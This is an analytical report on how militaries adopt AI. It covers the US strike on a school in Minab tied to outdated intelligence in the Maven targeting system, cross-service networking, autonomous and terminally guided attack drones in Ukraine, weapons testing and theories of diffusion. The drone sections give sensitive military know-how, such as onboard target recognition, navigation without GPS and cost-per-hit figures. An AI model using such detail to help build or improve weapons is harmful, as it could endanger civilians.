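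The building stood on land that was once part of a military compound. Satellite images show walls separating it from the base by 2017, and a football pitch and play markings in 2018. The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* reports that online maps labelled it as a school and that it had its own website. A preliminary military inquiry found in March that Central Command had used outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

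The Pentagon has not published its full investigation. Officials told Bloomberg that it had been nearly complete for months, and The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold it until after the congressional elections. The public knows of its findings only through officials who spoke anonymously and could not share everything.

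Accounts of the targeting describe a series of smaller failures. One American analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. The site was still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility when it went into Maven with the other candidates. The administration wanted an overwhelming first day, which left less time for checking. Work on target lists that had once taken staff hours now took several minutes in Maven.

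Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90%, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. None of these teams reviewed the school, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had not involved them in the planning. One person reviewing 1,000 targets in a ten-hour day has 36 seconds per target, compared with six minutes if ten people split the list. The officials could not say whether a review would have caught the mistake.

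Officials' accounts of AI's part in the error seem to conflict, but both can be true. In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and cited human error. In September, officials involved in the investigation told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too much on the AI in Maven. People had made the false classification years earlier, but some staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, and it did not. The officials could not explain where that expectation came from. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. There is no published report that Claude handled the school's file.

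United Nations investigators said in September that they had reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime. They found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that the failure "went beyond negligence". Their judgement is about the people who ordered and planned the attack, whatever software they used.

The 2019 note matters most for the conversion gap. The US government had the right information, but two systems were not connected, so it did not reach the planners. A better model would not have found the note. A model with access to commercial satellite images and online maps might well have noticed a school, but nobody had made that check part of the process. After the strike, Palantir added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already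 caught some anomalies. If so, the check was technically feasible soon after the strike, and quite possibly before the war, but nobody had decided to build it.

Defense One made a broader criticism in March, based on preliminary findings, that Maven lets targets move from list to strike faster than people can validate them. Later accounts partly support this, and also show that the same government had removed most of the validators.

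### Links between the services

Maven connects headquarters. Since 2019, under the name Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), the Pentagon has pursued the larger aim of letting any service's sensors guide any other service's weapons, with allies included. For example, an Air Force aircraft might find a ship and an Army battery might sink it. Feinberg cited Maven's importance to this plan to justify its new status.

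Other services connected their tools to Maven at a Scarlet Dragon exercise in October 2021, the Space Force followed in February 2023, and NATO members joined later that year. Most combatant commands now use the software. But the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found in April 2025 that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide CJADC2 and no way to track progress towards concrete goals. It also found that the services were duplicating each other's work, that restrictive rules kept them from sharing data, and that few people knew the lessons of earlier experiments.

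Ryan McLean, who led the Maven Smart System programme as it spread to the combatant commands, makes a similar complaint in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He writes that money and products are plentiful, but each product is being connected separately. The specifications needed to connect one system to another are scattered across networks with different owners, often as PDFs that software cannot easily use. An engineer at Fort Bragg and a data officer in the Pacific may be solving the same problem without knowing it. He adds that the Pentagon has "shelved in the interest of speed" any objective assessment of whether the new tools improve missions, which is one reason an anonymous official's round numbers are still the best-known measure of Maven's value.

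In a war against a stronger enemy, jamming and strikes on data centres would also break the network links that Maven's map depends on. The Pentagon is paying for software that lets many users change the same data over intermittent links, through a three-year, $100 million pilot by the defence company Anduril and two Army prototypes worth nearly $130 million in total. These, too, have to exchange data with other systems. A coding model could probably write many of the missing software connections quickly, once the engineers using it are allowed to see the specifications.

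## Autonomous drones and the limits of software

The gap between general-purpose AI and fielded capability is usually wider when the AI has to move a machine. A model that helps headquarters staff can run in a distant data centre, and a ten-second wait for its answer does little harm. A small attack drone has to carry its own computer as well as its battery, camera and explosive, and it may have less than a second to steer around a tree. Even when the software works, factories have to build another drone for almost every strike.

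Most of the evidence comes from Ukraine. Both armies there rely on first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers by video and usually crashes into the target. Former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov puts drones' share of battlefield strikes at 95% (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). Pilots still fly nearly all of these drones.

### What a drone must do without its pilot

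An FPV pilot loses control of the drone when a jammer drowns out the radio signal or a hill blocks it. To continue without the pilot, the drone has to recognise its target, track its own position and decide what to do when something unexpected happens.

Recognition is the most advanced of these skills. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, based on dozens of interviews and published in March 2025, reports that the range at which onboard software could recognise targets in combat had grown from 300 metres to about 1 kilometre. But Kate Bondar, a senior fellow at CSIS, says in Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* that the software can tell a tank from a person but cannot reliably tell a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. She partly blames the footage, which comes mostly from cheap analogue cameras.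 Steckler adds that software struggles to tell a destroyed vehicle from a working one, so a drone may be wasted on a wreck.

Drones normally navigate by satellite signals such as GPS, which both sides jam. Ukraine's long-range attack drones can instead compare what their cameras record with stored satellite and terrain images, along routes of more than 1,000 waypoints. This works best at high altitude, because a low-flying drone's camera records bushes and ditches from angles that satellite pictures don't show. Another method estimates the drone's movement from the way the ground shifts between video frames. It works less well at high altitude, where less detail on the ground is visible. The American company Skydio needed years to extend its version from 30 metres to 300. Weather affects both methods. In a test that the Kyiv Independent describes, light rain blurred a small drone's camera,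 and the drone went off course for about 20 minutes before it recovered.

Making decisions is the hardest part of drone autonomy. Military analyst Oleksii Hetman, in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, explains that a drone's software compares camera images with stored examples and adjusts the engines, but does not understand the situation as an operator does. Another expert UNN interviewed warns that an error during a 200-kilometre solo flight could turn the drone into a threat to friendly troops or civilians.

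### Weight, power and computing

A larger model could in principle recognise more and decide better, if a small drone could carry the computer and battery it needs.

Steckler reports that the best object detectors available for small devices perform roughly 30% worse than their laboratory versions. *A Review of Vision-Based Vehicle Detection for UAV-Based Traffic Monitoring* (2026) allows a partial check by comparing detectors of different sizes on a drone-class computer limited to 10 watts. The detectors are tested on drone pictures of Chinese cities and scored from 0 to 100, based on how many objects they find and how often they are right.

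| Detector | Score | Images per second | Energy per image (joules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11n (smallest) | 37.6 | 43.7 | 0.23 |
| YOLO11s | 41.6 | 24.5 | 0.41 |
| YOLO11m (medium) | 46.3 | 11.5 | 0.87 |

The smallest detector scores 19% lower than the medium one, but only about 1% lower on a second set of pictures, taken from high above roads in Cyprus. The loss therefore depends on how difficult the scene is. A 30% loss is plausible for cluttered scenes when the comparison is with the largest laboratory models, which the review did not run. The medium detector fits on the drone's computer, but it is slow. A drone flying at 25 metres a second would travel 2.2 metres between images with the medium detector and 0.6 metres with the smallest, which matters when the target is a moving truck.

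Vision-language models, which combine images with text and could help a drone reason about a scene, are slower still. Azimi, Farahani and colleagues (2026), in *Cloud, Edge, or Split?*, tested a tiny one on pictures of power lines and bridges. It has 256 million weights, about 1/1,500 as many as the largest open model in the WARBENCH planning test. Each request took 0.72 seconds on a server and 2.76 seconds on a drone-class computer, during which the same drone would fly 69 metres. Splitting the work between drone and server took 2.09 seconds, excluding transmission time, and requires a radio link that a jammer may have cut.

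*LiteVLA-H* (Williams, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reported a more encouraging result, getting steering commands about 20 times a second from a model of the same size on a more powerful onboard computer. The two tests differ in hardware and task, so comparing them reveals little about the speed of progress, but they do show that small models can be fast enough for simple guidance. Larger models remain impractical for light drones. *Vision-Language Navigation for Aerial Robots* (2026), a survey published in April, found that the few attempts to run such models on board responded too slowly for practical flight. In November, *A Hierarchical Onboard Vision-Language-Navigation Framework for Aerial Robots in Complex Environments* (2026) still listed stable control under heavy compression as an open problem.

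Steckler thinks a large aircraft such as Anduril's YFQ-44A, built to accompany fighter jets, will probably soon be able to carry the sensors and computers it needs to operate autonomously. He expects armed forces to end up with many cheap drones under human control and far fewer large autonomous ones.

### Training on the front line

Better chips would not fix the shortage of images from the places where drones would fight. By contrast, Steckler notes, the robotaxi company Waymo has more than 500,000 hours of driving data from the places where its cars operate, and it still uses remote staff to help cars out of difficult situations. The shortage is more basic at sea, where unmanned ships are still worse than people at detecting whales and dolphins.

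Ukraine has more combat footage than most countries and has organised some of it. A defence ministry team called Avengers wrote rules for labelling images, built a common dataset, and set aside a test collection that shows tanks in different colours, in bushes and under anti-drone nets. Manufacturers can ask for footage that matches their camera and flying height and train models on it inside the ministry's protected system. CSIS reports that small models trained this way analysed drone footage much more accurately than a single comprehensive one. They also fit on cheap chips, and engineers can retrain them quickly when the enemy changes its camouflage.

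### What terminal guidance achieved

Terminal guidance is the main form of autonomy that has spread widely at the front. The pilot flies the drone towards the target, marks it on the screen and flips a switch. In the version made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, one algorithm then follows the target while another flies the drone, and a separate neural network keeps correcting the target's outline. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes the company's current drone, in which the software takes over for the last 500 metres, so jamming the pilot's signal near the target has little effect.

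CSIS reported that this kind of guidance raised the share of drones that reach their targets from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. On average, one arrival therefore takes fewer than 1.5 drones instead of 5 to 10. Steckler puts the price of a Fourth Law module at $300, while CSIS and Kyiv Independent put it at $50 to $100. Suppose the drone itself costs $500 and arrivals rise from 15% to 75%.

without guidance: $500 ÷ 0.15 ≈ $3,300 per arrival

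with a $300 module: $800 ÷ 0.75 ≈ $1,070 per arrival

Even at the higher price, the module cuts the cost per arrival by about two thirds. The saving is much smaller for good pilots, who CSIS says succeed 30–50% of the time without the module. At 40%, each arrival costs only $1,250 without it, so terminal guidance is worth most to an army with many inexperienced pilots.

The percentages come from interviews, and they measure how often drones reach their targets, not how often they destroy them. According to CSIS, a guided drone will probably hit the tank, but perhaps not in a place where the explosion destroys it. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of The Fourth Law, cites preliminary results from one brigade that went from 20% to 80% with his company's products. He sells them, and Bondar suspects that marketing drives much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones. A large improvement is still plausible,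 because the software takes over at the point where jamming and delayed video cause pilots to miss.

These results did not come from frontier models. Azhnyuk told NPR that his software is "very different" from the AI in data centres that powers Claude, and called his drones "sort of calculators". Much of Ukraine's software builds on free programs such as YOLOv8, an earlier relative of the detectors in the table above. The Kyiv Independent compares selecting a target to the focus tracking on an ordinary digital camera.

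| Use | AI involved | Frontier model? |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal guidance on FPV drones | Small networks that recognise and follow an image | No |
| Navigation of long-range drones | Software that matches camera views to stored maps | No |
| Analysis of drone footage in Ukraine | Small vision models, each for one type of footage | No |
| Experimental drones that follow written instructions | Small or compressed vision-language models on board | Only through a link to a data centre |
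| Targeting at US headquarters | Computer vision, with Claude and later other models | Yes |

### Pilots and swarms

Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. Breaking Defense (2025) reported an outside estimate, by Bondar, that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025. The technology has since spread, and by October 2026 dozens of Ukrainian units were using The Fourth Law's drone. The company told NPR that humans still select the target.

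A pilot also has to fly the drone to within sight of that target, so Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and kept recruiting even as autonomous features became more common. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (June 2025) explains that operators also have to modify and retrain the software for new conditions.

Drones in a swarm share information and divide up the work, which would let one pilot control many aircraft. CSIS found only small experiments in early 2025. In January 2026 Azhnyuk called the state of swarming "overstated", and Steckler, writing in August, judged the technology immature and still dependent on at least one pilot. Azhnyuk's doubt carries some weight because he wants full autonomy and thinks it could multiply Ukraine's FPV forces by 100, although the companies selling swarms may be his rivals. He told Kyiv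 Independent that one-off demonstrations of full autonomy were already feasible but mass deployment was still far off. Andriy Chulyk of Sine Engineering, which makes drone guidance modules, said his company was not pursuing full autonomy and pointed to Tesla's ten years of work on self-driving cars.

### Building drones by the million

An army can copy a better guidance program onto all its drones in days, but building the drones takes much longer. If it wants a million and its factories make 50,000 a month, the last one arrives after 20 months, and by then the software on the first is probably obsolete.

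Ukraine and Russia each make millions of unmanned systems a year. UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026) reports that Ukraine plans to produce 8 to 9 million FPV drones in 2026, according to Yegor Firsov, a Ukrainian soldier and former member of parliament. Steckler puts Ukraine's actual use at roughly 9,000 drones a day, or more than 3 million a year. Ukraine also approves new models in as little as two weeks.

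Ukraine and the United States both depend on cheap Chinese parts. Ukraine assembled 96% of the drones its forces used in 2024 but still needs Chinese components, even though China has banned the sale of key ones to it. The United States is in a weaker position. Chinese companies hold 90% of its commercial drone market and supply batteries and rare earths that American manufacturers need. American companies lead in advanced chips such as Nvidia's Jetson, which run the AI on many drones. But a drone needs many more simple chips for flight control, radio and sensors, and China is on track to control that market. American export controls have not kept Jetsons out of Russian drones, because Russia buys them through intermediaries.

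US law restricts Chinese components in weapons, and one manufacturer, which has an interest in looser rules, told Steckler that this makes building drones in the United States "literally 100 times more expensive". Wages would explain only part of a difference that large, since a Ukrainian drone company pays its average worker about $500 a month, roughly a tenth of what comparable Americans earn. The AI boom also makes production harder, because makers of unmanned ships have to compete with data centre builders for Caterpillar engines.

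Money can ease some of these limits, and the Army's SkyFoundry programme aims for millions of drones within two to three years. But new suppliers of motors and batteries take years to build up, and in a war with China the United States would need them on the first day.

### Replicator and LUCAS

Two American programmes show how much the organisation of production matters. Replicator had delivered hundreds of systems by August 2025 instead of the planned thousands, and even those thousands would have lasted less than a day at Ukraine's rate of use. By contrast, the small company SpektreWorks won a contract in summer 2025 for its one-way attack drone, the Low-cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System (LUCAS), which flew in combat against Iran less than a year later.

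Replicator had no budget of its own. The deputy defence secretary, Kathleen Hicks, presented this as a way to avoid new bureaucracy, but the money came through the armed services, which made the team use the services' existing contracts. A committee of the services chose the aircraft, and most of those delivered were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each and had struggled in Ukraine. One office managed the Switchblade's airframe and another managed its explosive.

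SpektreWorks faced far fewer decisions. Its engineers copied the Shahed, the Iranian attack drone that Russia has launched at Ukraine in huge numbers, so they already knew the design worked. A single $30 million contract paid for the work, under a programme that Congress and the Pentagon had set up in 2022 to speed up fielding. The company may have had as few as 15 employees. When the war with Iran began, commanders had an immediate use for the drone.

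The comparison somewhat favours LUCAS, which was fielded quickly, because Replicator's goal was quantity. If a LUCAS costs about as much as a Shahed, roughly $35,000, then $30 million would buy at most about 860 of them, which is also in the hundreds. Steckler says it is unclear how many SpektreWorks can build. The Pentagon has shown with LUCAS that it can field one simple, proven machine within a year, but not that it can field tens of thousands. The quality of the AI did not decide the outcome of either programme.

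### Large effects from cheap technology

Ukrainian forces also avoid jamming without AI by flying drones that unroll a thin fibre-optic cable behind them. These drones have no radio signal to jam, and the pilot keeps a clear picture until impact. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that they make up 70% of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth. A Ukrainian fibre-optic drone also won the first phase of the Pentagon's Drone Dominance competition with 99.3 points out of 100, more than ten ahead of the runner-up. The cable limits range and movement, so these drones do not replace autonomy everywhere, but they do much of what terminal guidance was meant to do.

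The Shahed is a more extreme case. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* estimates that fewer than 10% hit their targets, which implies a cost of at least $350,000 per hit, but still ranks the Shahed as Russia's most cost-effective strike weapon. Large salvos wear down air defences even when most of the drones miss.

Russia's Lancet, a more accurate attack drone, costs $30,000 to $35,000 and uses smuggled Jetsons. In *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, Ruzic (2026) cites a Russian claim that 77.7% of Lancets hit their targets, and argues that the American gap in military AI is institutional, not technological. He argues that sanctions and shortages forced Russia to value speed and low cost, while Western programmes take five to ten years. The hit rate comes from one side in the war. The argument also compares an army at war with armies at peace, so fighting may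 explain Russia's speed better than scarcity does. But the conclusion about institutions fits the American record on Replicator and does not depend on Russian statistics.

In 2026, the lack of a frontier model rarely holds small drones back. Cheap motors, trained pilots, recent footage and a customer who can buy quickly have mattered more. This could change if compact models learn to find and choose targets reliably after a drone loses its link to the pilot. One pilot could then launch many drones, and the supply of pilots would no longer limit an attack.

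ZIR System, which makes a target-recognition kit, needs from several weeks to a month to fit it to a new type of drone, so an army at war with drones already in production could probably field terminal guidance within months. In peacetime, an army without suppliers should expect to need years just to acquire enough drones. Nobody can responsibly predict when small drones will be able to choose their own targets in cluttered terrain, because researchers have not yet made the necessary models work on board.

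## Testing, doctrine and training

A drone or targeting program can work well for its makers and still be useless to an ordinary unit. Someone first has to show that it works in combat conditions, decide how units should fight with it, and train them to do so. These steps involve little programming, and in peacetime they can take longer than writing the software.

### Testing a model that keeps changing

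Weapons testers have traditionally worked with a fixed design. The maker finishes designing a missile, testers fire several, and if enough hit, the military buys thousands of identical copies and keeps them for decades. US law requires field tests under realistic combat conditions, with typical military users. Steckler cites a RAND estimate that testing accounts for 21% of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft and 15% for guided weapons.

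Testing also takes time. The Fire Scout helicopter needed six years of development and assessment between its first flight and its clearance in 2019. Accidents grounded the fleet for months in 2020, and in 2024 the Navy decided to give up the aircraft. THAAD, a missile defence system that US forces now rely on in the Middle East, began its tests in 1995 and did not reach the field until 2008. Lockheed, which builds it, blamed years of failed tests on rushed development and poor quality control.

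Kane and Chaudhry call the traditional approach "test now, deploy forever". It breaks down with a frontier model because the developer replaces the model every few months, and each test result applies to only one version. The same model also does many different jobs, and a good score on summarising reports is weak evidence of how well it picks targets. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), most of them from the Pentagon's AI office, add in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* that small changes in the input can produce large changes in the output, so testers cannot infer from a few cases how the model will behave in similar ones. Performance can also drift while the model stays the same, for instance when a sensor wears out. They recommend repeating tests throughout a system's life, at intervals and after particular events.

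If a developer releases a new model every 4 months and testing begins on the day of release, a 1-month test lets troops use a tested version of the newest model for 3 months out of every 4. A 3-month test cuts that to 1 month in 4. Once testing takes 4 months or longer, troops always have to choose between an older model and an untested one. At that pace, the developer would release 18 models during Fire Scout's six years.

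Software does have one great advantage over missiles, which is that trials are cheap. If a system passes *n* independent trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below roughly

3 ÷ *n*

Showing a failure rate below 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure, and below 0.1% about 3,000. No military could afford 3,000 test shots of an expensive missile, but it could put 3,000 questions to a language model overnight. Writing the questions, agreeing on the right answers and making the cases resemble the next war takes longer. Testers can reuse most of that work on every new model if the questions stay secret from the developers. Trials with operators remain slow because people have to take part.

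The United States has published no recent test of this kind for Maven, its main targeting system. In evaluations by the 18th Airborne Corps in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Kane and Chaudhry. Those figures predate the war with Iran and the addition of Claude to the system, and Maven may have improved a great deal since. The Pentagon mostly relies on benchmarks that sellers provide, so outsiders have no independent way to check.

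Security officials also judge something different from testers. They grant an authority to operate based on whether software endangers the network, so a fast approval does not show that the software gives good answers. Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, says that such an approval usually takes three to six months or longer, while Kane and Chaudhry say that a single one can take 12 to 18 months. Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, adds that the services need not accept each other's test evidence. If the Air Force certified a model that predicts failures in aircraft engines, the Navy would start testing again before using it on ships' turbines. Ships differ enough from aircraft to justify some new tests, but the services also disagree about how much evidence is enough.

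### What the purchasing rules say about AI

The Pentagon buys most of its custom software through the Software Acquisition Pathway. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examined whether the pathway and the rules around it tell a programme office what to do when the software learns from data. They invented two programmes and followed each through the required planning documents. One was for an AI that combined images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets near the front. The other, for comparison, was for conventional software that planned fuel-efficient flights.

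They rated the guidance "explicit" where it gave a direct instruction, "partial" where it was relevant but too vague to follow consistently, and "absent" where there was none.

| Concern | Rating for the targeting AI | What the rules leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Explicit | The AI-specific advice is in supplementary documents that an office may overlook |
| Data and the rights to it | Partial | Standards for the origin, labelling and versions of training data |
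| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | A record linking each release to the data and model behind it |
| Management after fielding | Partial | How far performance must fall before the office retrains the model or seeks new approval |
| Human oversight | Partial | A fixed check that people can override the system |

The same rules were generally sufficient for the flight planner. The AI did best on testing, which seems to contradict the complaint that test methods cannot handle AI. But the rules are much clearer about how to test a model before release than about when to retest one that has changed. An office could treat a new model as an ordinary software update and skip the retest without realizing it.

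One person assigned all the ratings, because only one of the two researchers had worked in defence acquisition. The scenarios also stop at the planning stage. The study is therefore good evidence of what the documents contain, but it does not show how real offices behave, since an experienced team can write its own triggers for retesting.

Fewer people are now available to follow the advice. In May 2025 Hegseth cut back the office that independently checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Steckler puts the cut at nearly 74% of its staff and 80% of its budget, while Kane and Chaudhry say it lost roughly half its staff. The larger staff figure probably includes contractors. The office had seven days to make the change and has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. The AI governance unit in the Pentagon's AI office began writing clearer test procedures in spring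 2026, then lost staff to a resignation scheme and an order to return to the workplace. Congress had authorised a test environment for AI, an evaluation team and an oversight committee, but as of August the Pentagon had missed the deadline for all three.

### Learning to fight with a new system

Cutting tests can get a system fielded sooner, but units may then leave it switched off. The warship captain who put off an AI update during the 2024 fighting with the Houthis had the software available but seems to have lacked a reason to rely on it with missiles in the air. He would have needed testing to show where it fails, doctrine to set out when his crew should override it and who answers for a wrong decision, and training to make this knowledge habitual before the crew had to act on it in seconds.

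Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, recommend that doctrine spell out where AI informs or speeds up command decisions, and that officers learn to recognise when its advice conflicts with their orders or the rules on using force. Their paper is an opinion piece, but accidents in Iraq in 2003 support the second point. US Patriot air-defence batteries, running largely on automatic, shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. According to Kane and Chaudhry, a Pentagon advisory panel later found that the operators had no way to question the system when its assumptions stopped holding. Training needs to correct too much trust in such systems as well as too little.

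The Army's attempt to pair Apache attack helicopters with Shadow drones went wrong more slowly. It began with a success in Iraq in 2006, when a task force combined drones and Apaches and, by its commander's account, raised the share of successful missions from 80% to as much as 95%. Starting in 2014, the Army put Apaches and Shadows under one command. The Shadow took a long time to launch and could not fly in wind and rain that an Apache could handle. Already busy Apache crews had to deal with its technical problems from a poorly connected cockpit. Units began deploying without their Shadows.

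The Army kept pairing drones with helicopters until 2025 and spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the idea. Steckler, who served in one of the squadrons, says it won an award as the top aviation battalion in 2021 partly for its commitment to the pairing. He blames a culture that promoted officers for reporting success and gave junior leaders no way to say the drones were useless. The Army also treated the drone as an extra pair of eyes for helicopter pilots and never worked out what else it could do. The infantry had valued the same aircraft for watching the ground.

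AI could have done some of the crews' work, but it would not have shortened the Shadow's launch or made the aircraft fit for bad weather. Even a flawless test of the drone alone might not have exposed the problem, which was the role the Army gave it.

Training takes longer the more the user has to do by hand. Army operators of larger drones train for at least a year before flying real missions. The Army offers a three-week course for small drones, and the Marines' courses last two to fifteen days. Soldiers in Ukraine say that an FPV pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective, so the American courses probably turn out beginners. A chatbot for office work needs far less training, as the 1.7 million users who joined GenAI.mil within seven months suggest, although signing up does not prove skill.

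### Theories of why adoption is slow

The political scientist Michael Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that whether armed forces absorb a new technology or merely buy it depends on money and organisational change. A technology is easier to afford when each unit is cheap and civilian buyers share development costs. Organisational change is harder for a force that defines its main task narrowly, experiments little, or has had decades to settle into its habits. Aircraft carriers required a lot of money and organisational change, and few navies mastered them. When a technology is cheap but requires great organisational change, a newcomer can overtake an established power.

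Commercial models are cheap for a military to buy, so on this theory they should spread fast where they fit existing work and slowly where they threaten a branch or a career. This fits the evidence that Maven adopted Claude quickly while Apache squadrons treated drones as accessories for a decade. The theory also explains why governments create new organisations. Ukraine set up a separate branch for unmanned systems in 2024, and Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026. Two months later, an internal memo set deadlines for settling the command's details (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Money still matters more than the price of a model suggests, because drones need factories and secret networks need data centres. The Pentagon's latest budget request includes $4.2 billion for its own AI infrastructure.

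Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that a general-purpose technology yields its benefits only when it spreads through many activities, which requires a large number of ordinary engineers. In his account, the United States gained more than Germany in the late 19th century because it trained more mechanical engineers and spread machine production more widely, although German chemists were the best in the world. For AI, this implies that a few months' lead in models matters less than having someone in every unit who can use them. Steckler expects the Army's new career path for AI officers to produce too few of them because it requires graduate-level qualifications, and soldiers in an existing AI scholars' programme have had worse promotion prospects than the Army as a whole.

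Cyber operations fit Ding's theory less well, because a small team with the best model can break into a network without the rest of the military learning new skills. A language model takes instructions in plain English, so each user needs less help from engineers than a factory owner once needed to install electric motors. If that holds for military work outside the office, AI could spread faster than earlier general-purpose technologies did.

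In *Engines of Power* (2023), Ding and Allan Dafoe conclude from the history of electricity that a general-purpose technology changes military power broadly, after a long delay, and partly by making the civilian economy more productive. Armies were using the telegraph by the 1850s, but radar did not become important until around 1940, almost 60 years after the first public power stations opened. By analogy, today's targeting software would correspond to the telegraph, and AI's largest effects would come much later and favour countries with strong AI industries. Language models were part of a targeting system in a large war little more than three years after ChatGPT's release. That is fast, but an early first use is compatible with a long wait for the larger effects, and two years of evidence is too little to settle a theory about changes that take decades.

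Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay base their argument in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) on the economic principle that when the price of one thing falls, the things people use with it become more valuable. Machine learning makes prediction easier, which raises the value of good data and of judgement, meaning deciding which outcomes matter. Both are scarce in war, because enemies hide or falsify data and commanders disagree about aims. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect AI to make armed forces more complicated and human judgement more important. The strike on the school in Minab fits their argument closely, because the supply of targets had grown while the teams that weighed harm to civilians had shrunk.

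Newer models raise another problem for the theory. Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote about statistical prediction, but a frontier model can also draft a plan, compare alternatives and give reasons, which they would mostly have left to people. In the Air Force's 2025 trial, the best tool produced far more usable plans than the human participants. People still set the goals and supplied the facts, so judgement remains part of the work, but a smaller part.

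Stephen Biddle is the most sceptical of the group about technology. His *Military Power* (2004) argues that how an army uses its forces matters more than what weapons it has. Armies that spread out, hide, pin the enemy down with fire and make infantry, tanks and artillery work together suffer much less from each new generation of weapons than armies that do not. These methods are hard, and many armies never learn them. On this argument, AI-assisted targeting should be devastating against troops in the open and much less so against troops who have learned to conceal themselves. Both armies in Ukraine now use decoys, false bunkers, smoke and cloaks that mask body heat. But drones carry out 95% of battlefield strikes, by Fedorov's count, and they may find even small, well-hidden groups. Testing Biddle's argument would require comparing the losses of skilled and unskilled units in the same sector,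 and neither army publishes those figures.

### What war speeds up

All of these theories allow that a shock can make an organisation change faster. Steckler expects a total war with an equal opponent to remove political obstacles first and speed up the bureaucracy soon afterwards. The cases below suggest that a shock shortens some steps much more than others.

| Step | Case | Time |
|---|---|---|
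| Testing and approving an unmanned system | Ukraine before 2022 | 1 to 2 years |
| Testing and approving an unmanned system | Ukraine at war | As little as 2 weeks |
| Training a drone operator | US Army, larger drones | At least a year |
| Training a drone operator | Ukraine, FPV drones | About 3 months |
| Absorbing a new fighter jet | Ukraine, American-made F-16s | 15 months from the US decision to the first arrivals, then several more before regular use |
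| Rethinking doctrine | US forces in Iraq and Afghanistan | Several years before serious work on new counterinsurgency doctrine began |

The two training cases involve different aircraft, so war explains only part of the difference between them. Approval times give a cleaner comparison. Ukraine cut them by a factor of 26 or more, which was possible because its drones are cheap and a failed one does little damage. A soldier told Steckler: "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." That approach doesn't suit a missile defence system or a model that chooses targets in a city, because a single failure could do serious damage. During the Second World War, the United States rushed the B-29 bomber into production before testing was complete, and engine trouble destroyed more of the aircraft than the enemy did.

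When approval takes only two weeks, the three months of pilot training determine when a drone unit is ready. War removes much of the wait for approval and funding, but less of the time people need to practise. It also doesn't immediately end resistance to new weapons. Ukrainian leaders at first dismissed FPV drones, and later fibre-optic ones, as too primitive, and accepted them only after Russia had gained an early advantage.

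A distant war creates even less pressure. US forces in Iraq urgently requested vehicles that could withstand roadside bombs, and delays of several years led to hundreds of deaths. Ruzic doubts that any country can match Ukraine's speed without facing similar danger. Ukrainian charities buy equipment within days, a state programme called Brave1 moves civilian technology into combat within weeks, and developers update software alongside the units that use it. He thinks peacetime armies can copy parts of this, such as sending engineers to live with units, but that Ukrainians tolerate the rest only because their country's survival is at stake.

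### The American attempt to go faster

The Trump administration has tried to make the peacetime bureaucracy work at wartime speed. In a speech at SpaceX in January 2026, Hegseth said that barriers to AI, including testing, would count as "operational risks" and that the Pentagon was "blowing up these barriers", as Lopez reported in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Hegseth created a board that can waive the Pentagon's own requirements, but it cannot waive the statute on realistic field tests. Courtney objects that the board deals with obstacles one at a time, after they have caused a delay. He would match the level of review to the danger, with a 72-hour automatic check for chatbots, a 15-day review for tools such as maintenance forecasts, and full testing for weapons and targeting. He does not estimate what this would cost.

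Hegseth's strategy also named seven flagship "pace-setting projects":

- Swarm Forge, to find and spread new ways of fighting with AI
- Agent Network, to build AI agents for battle management
- Ender's Foundry, to improve simulations
- Open Arsenal, to turn technical intelligence into new capabilities faster
- Project Grant, on deterrence
- GenAI.mil, the portal for general-purpose models
- Enterprise Agents, for office work

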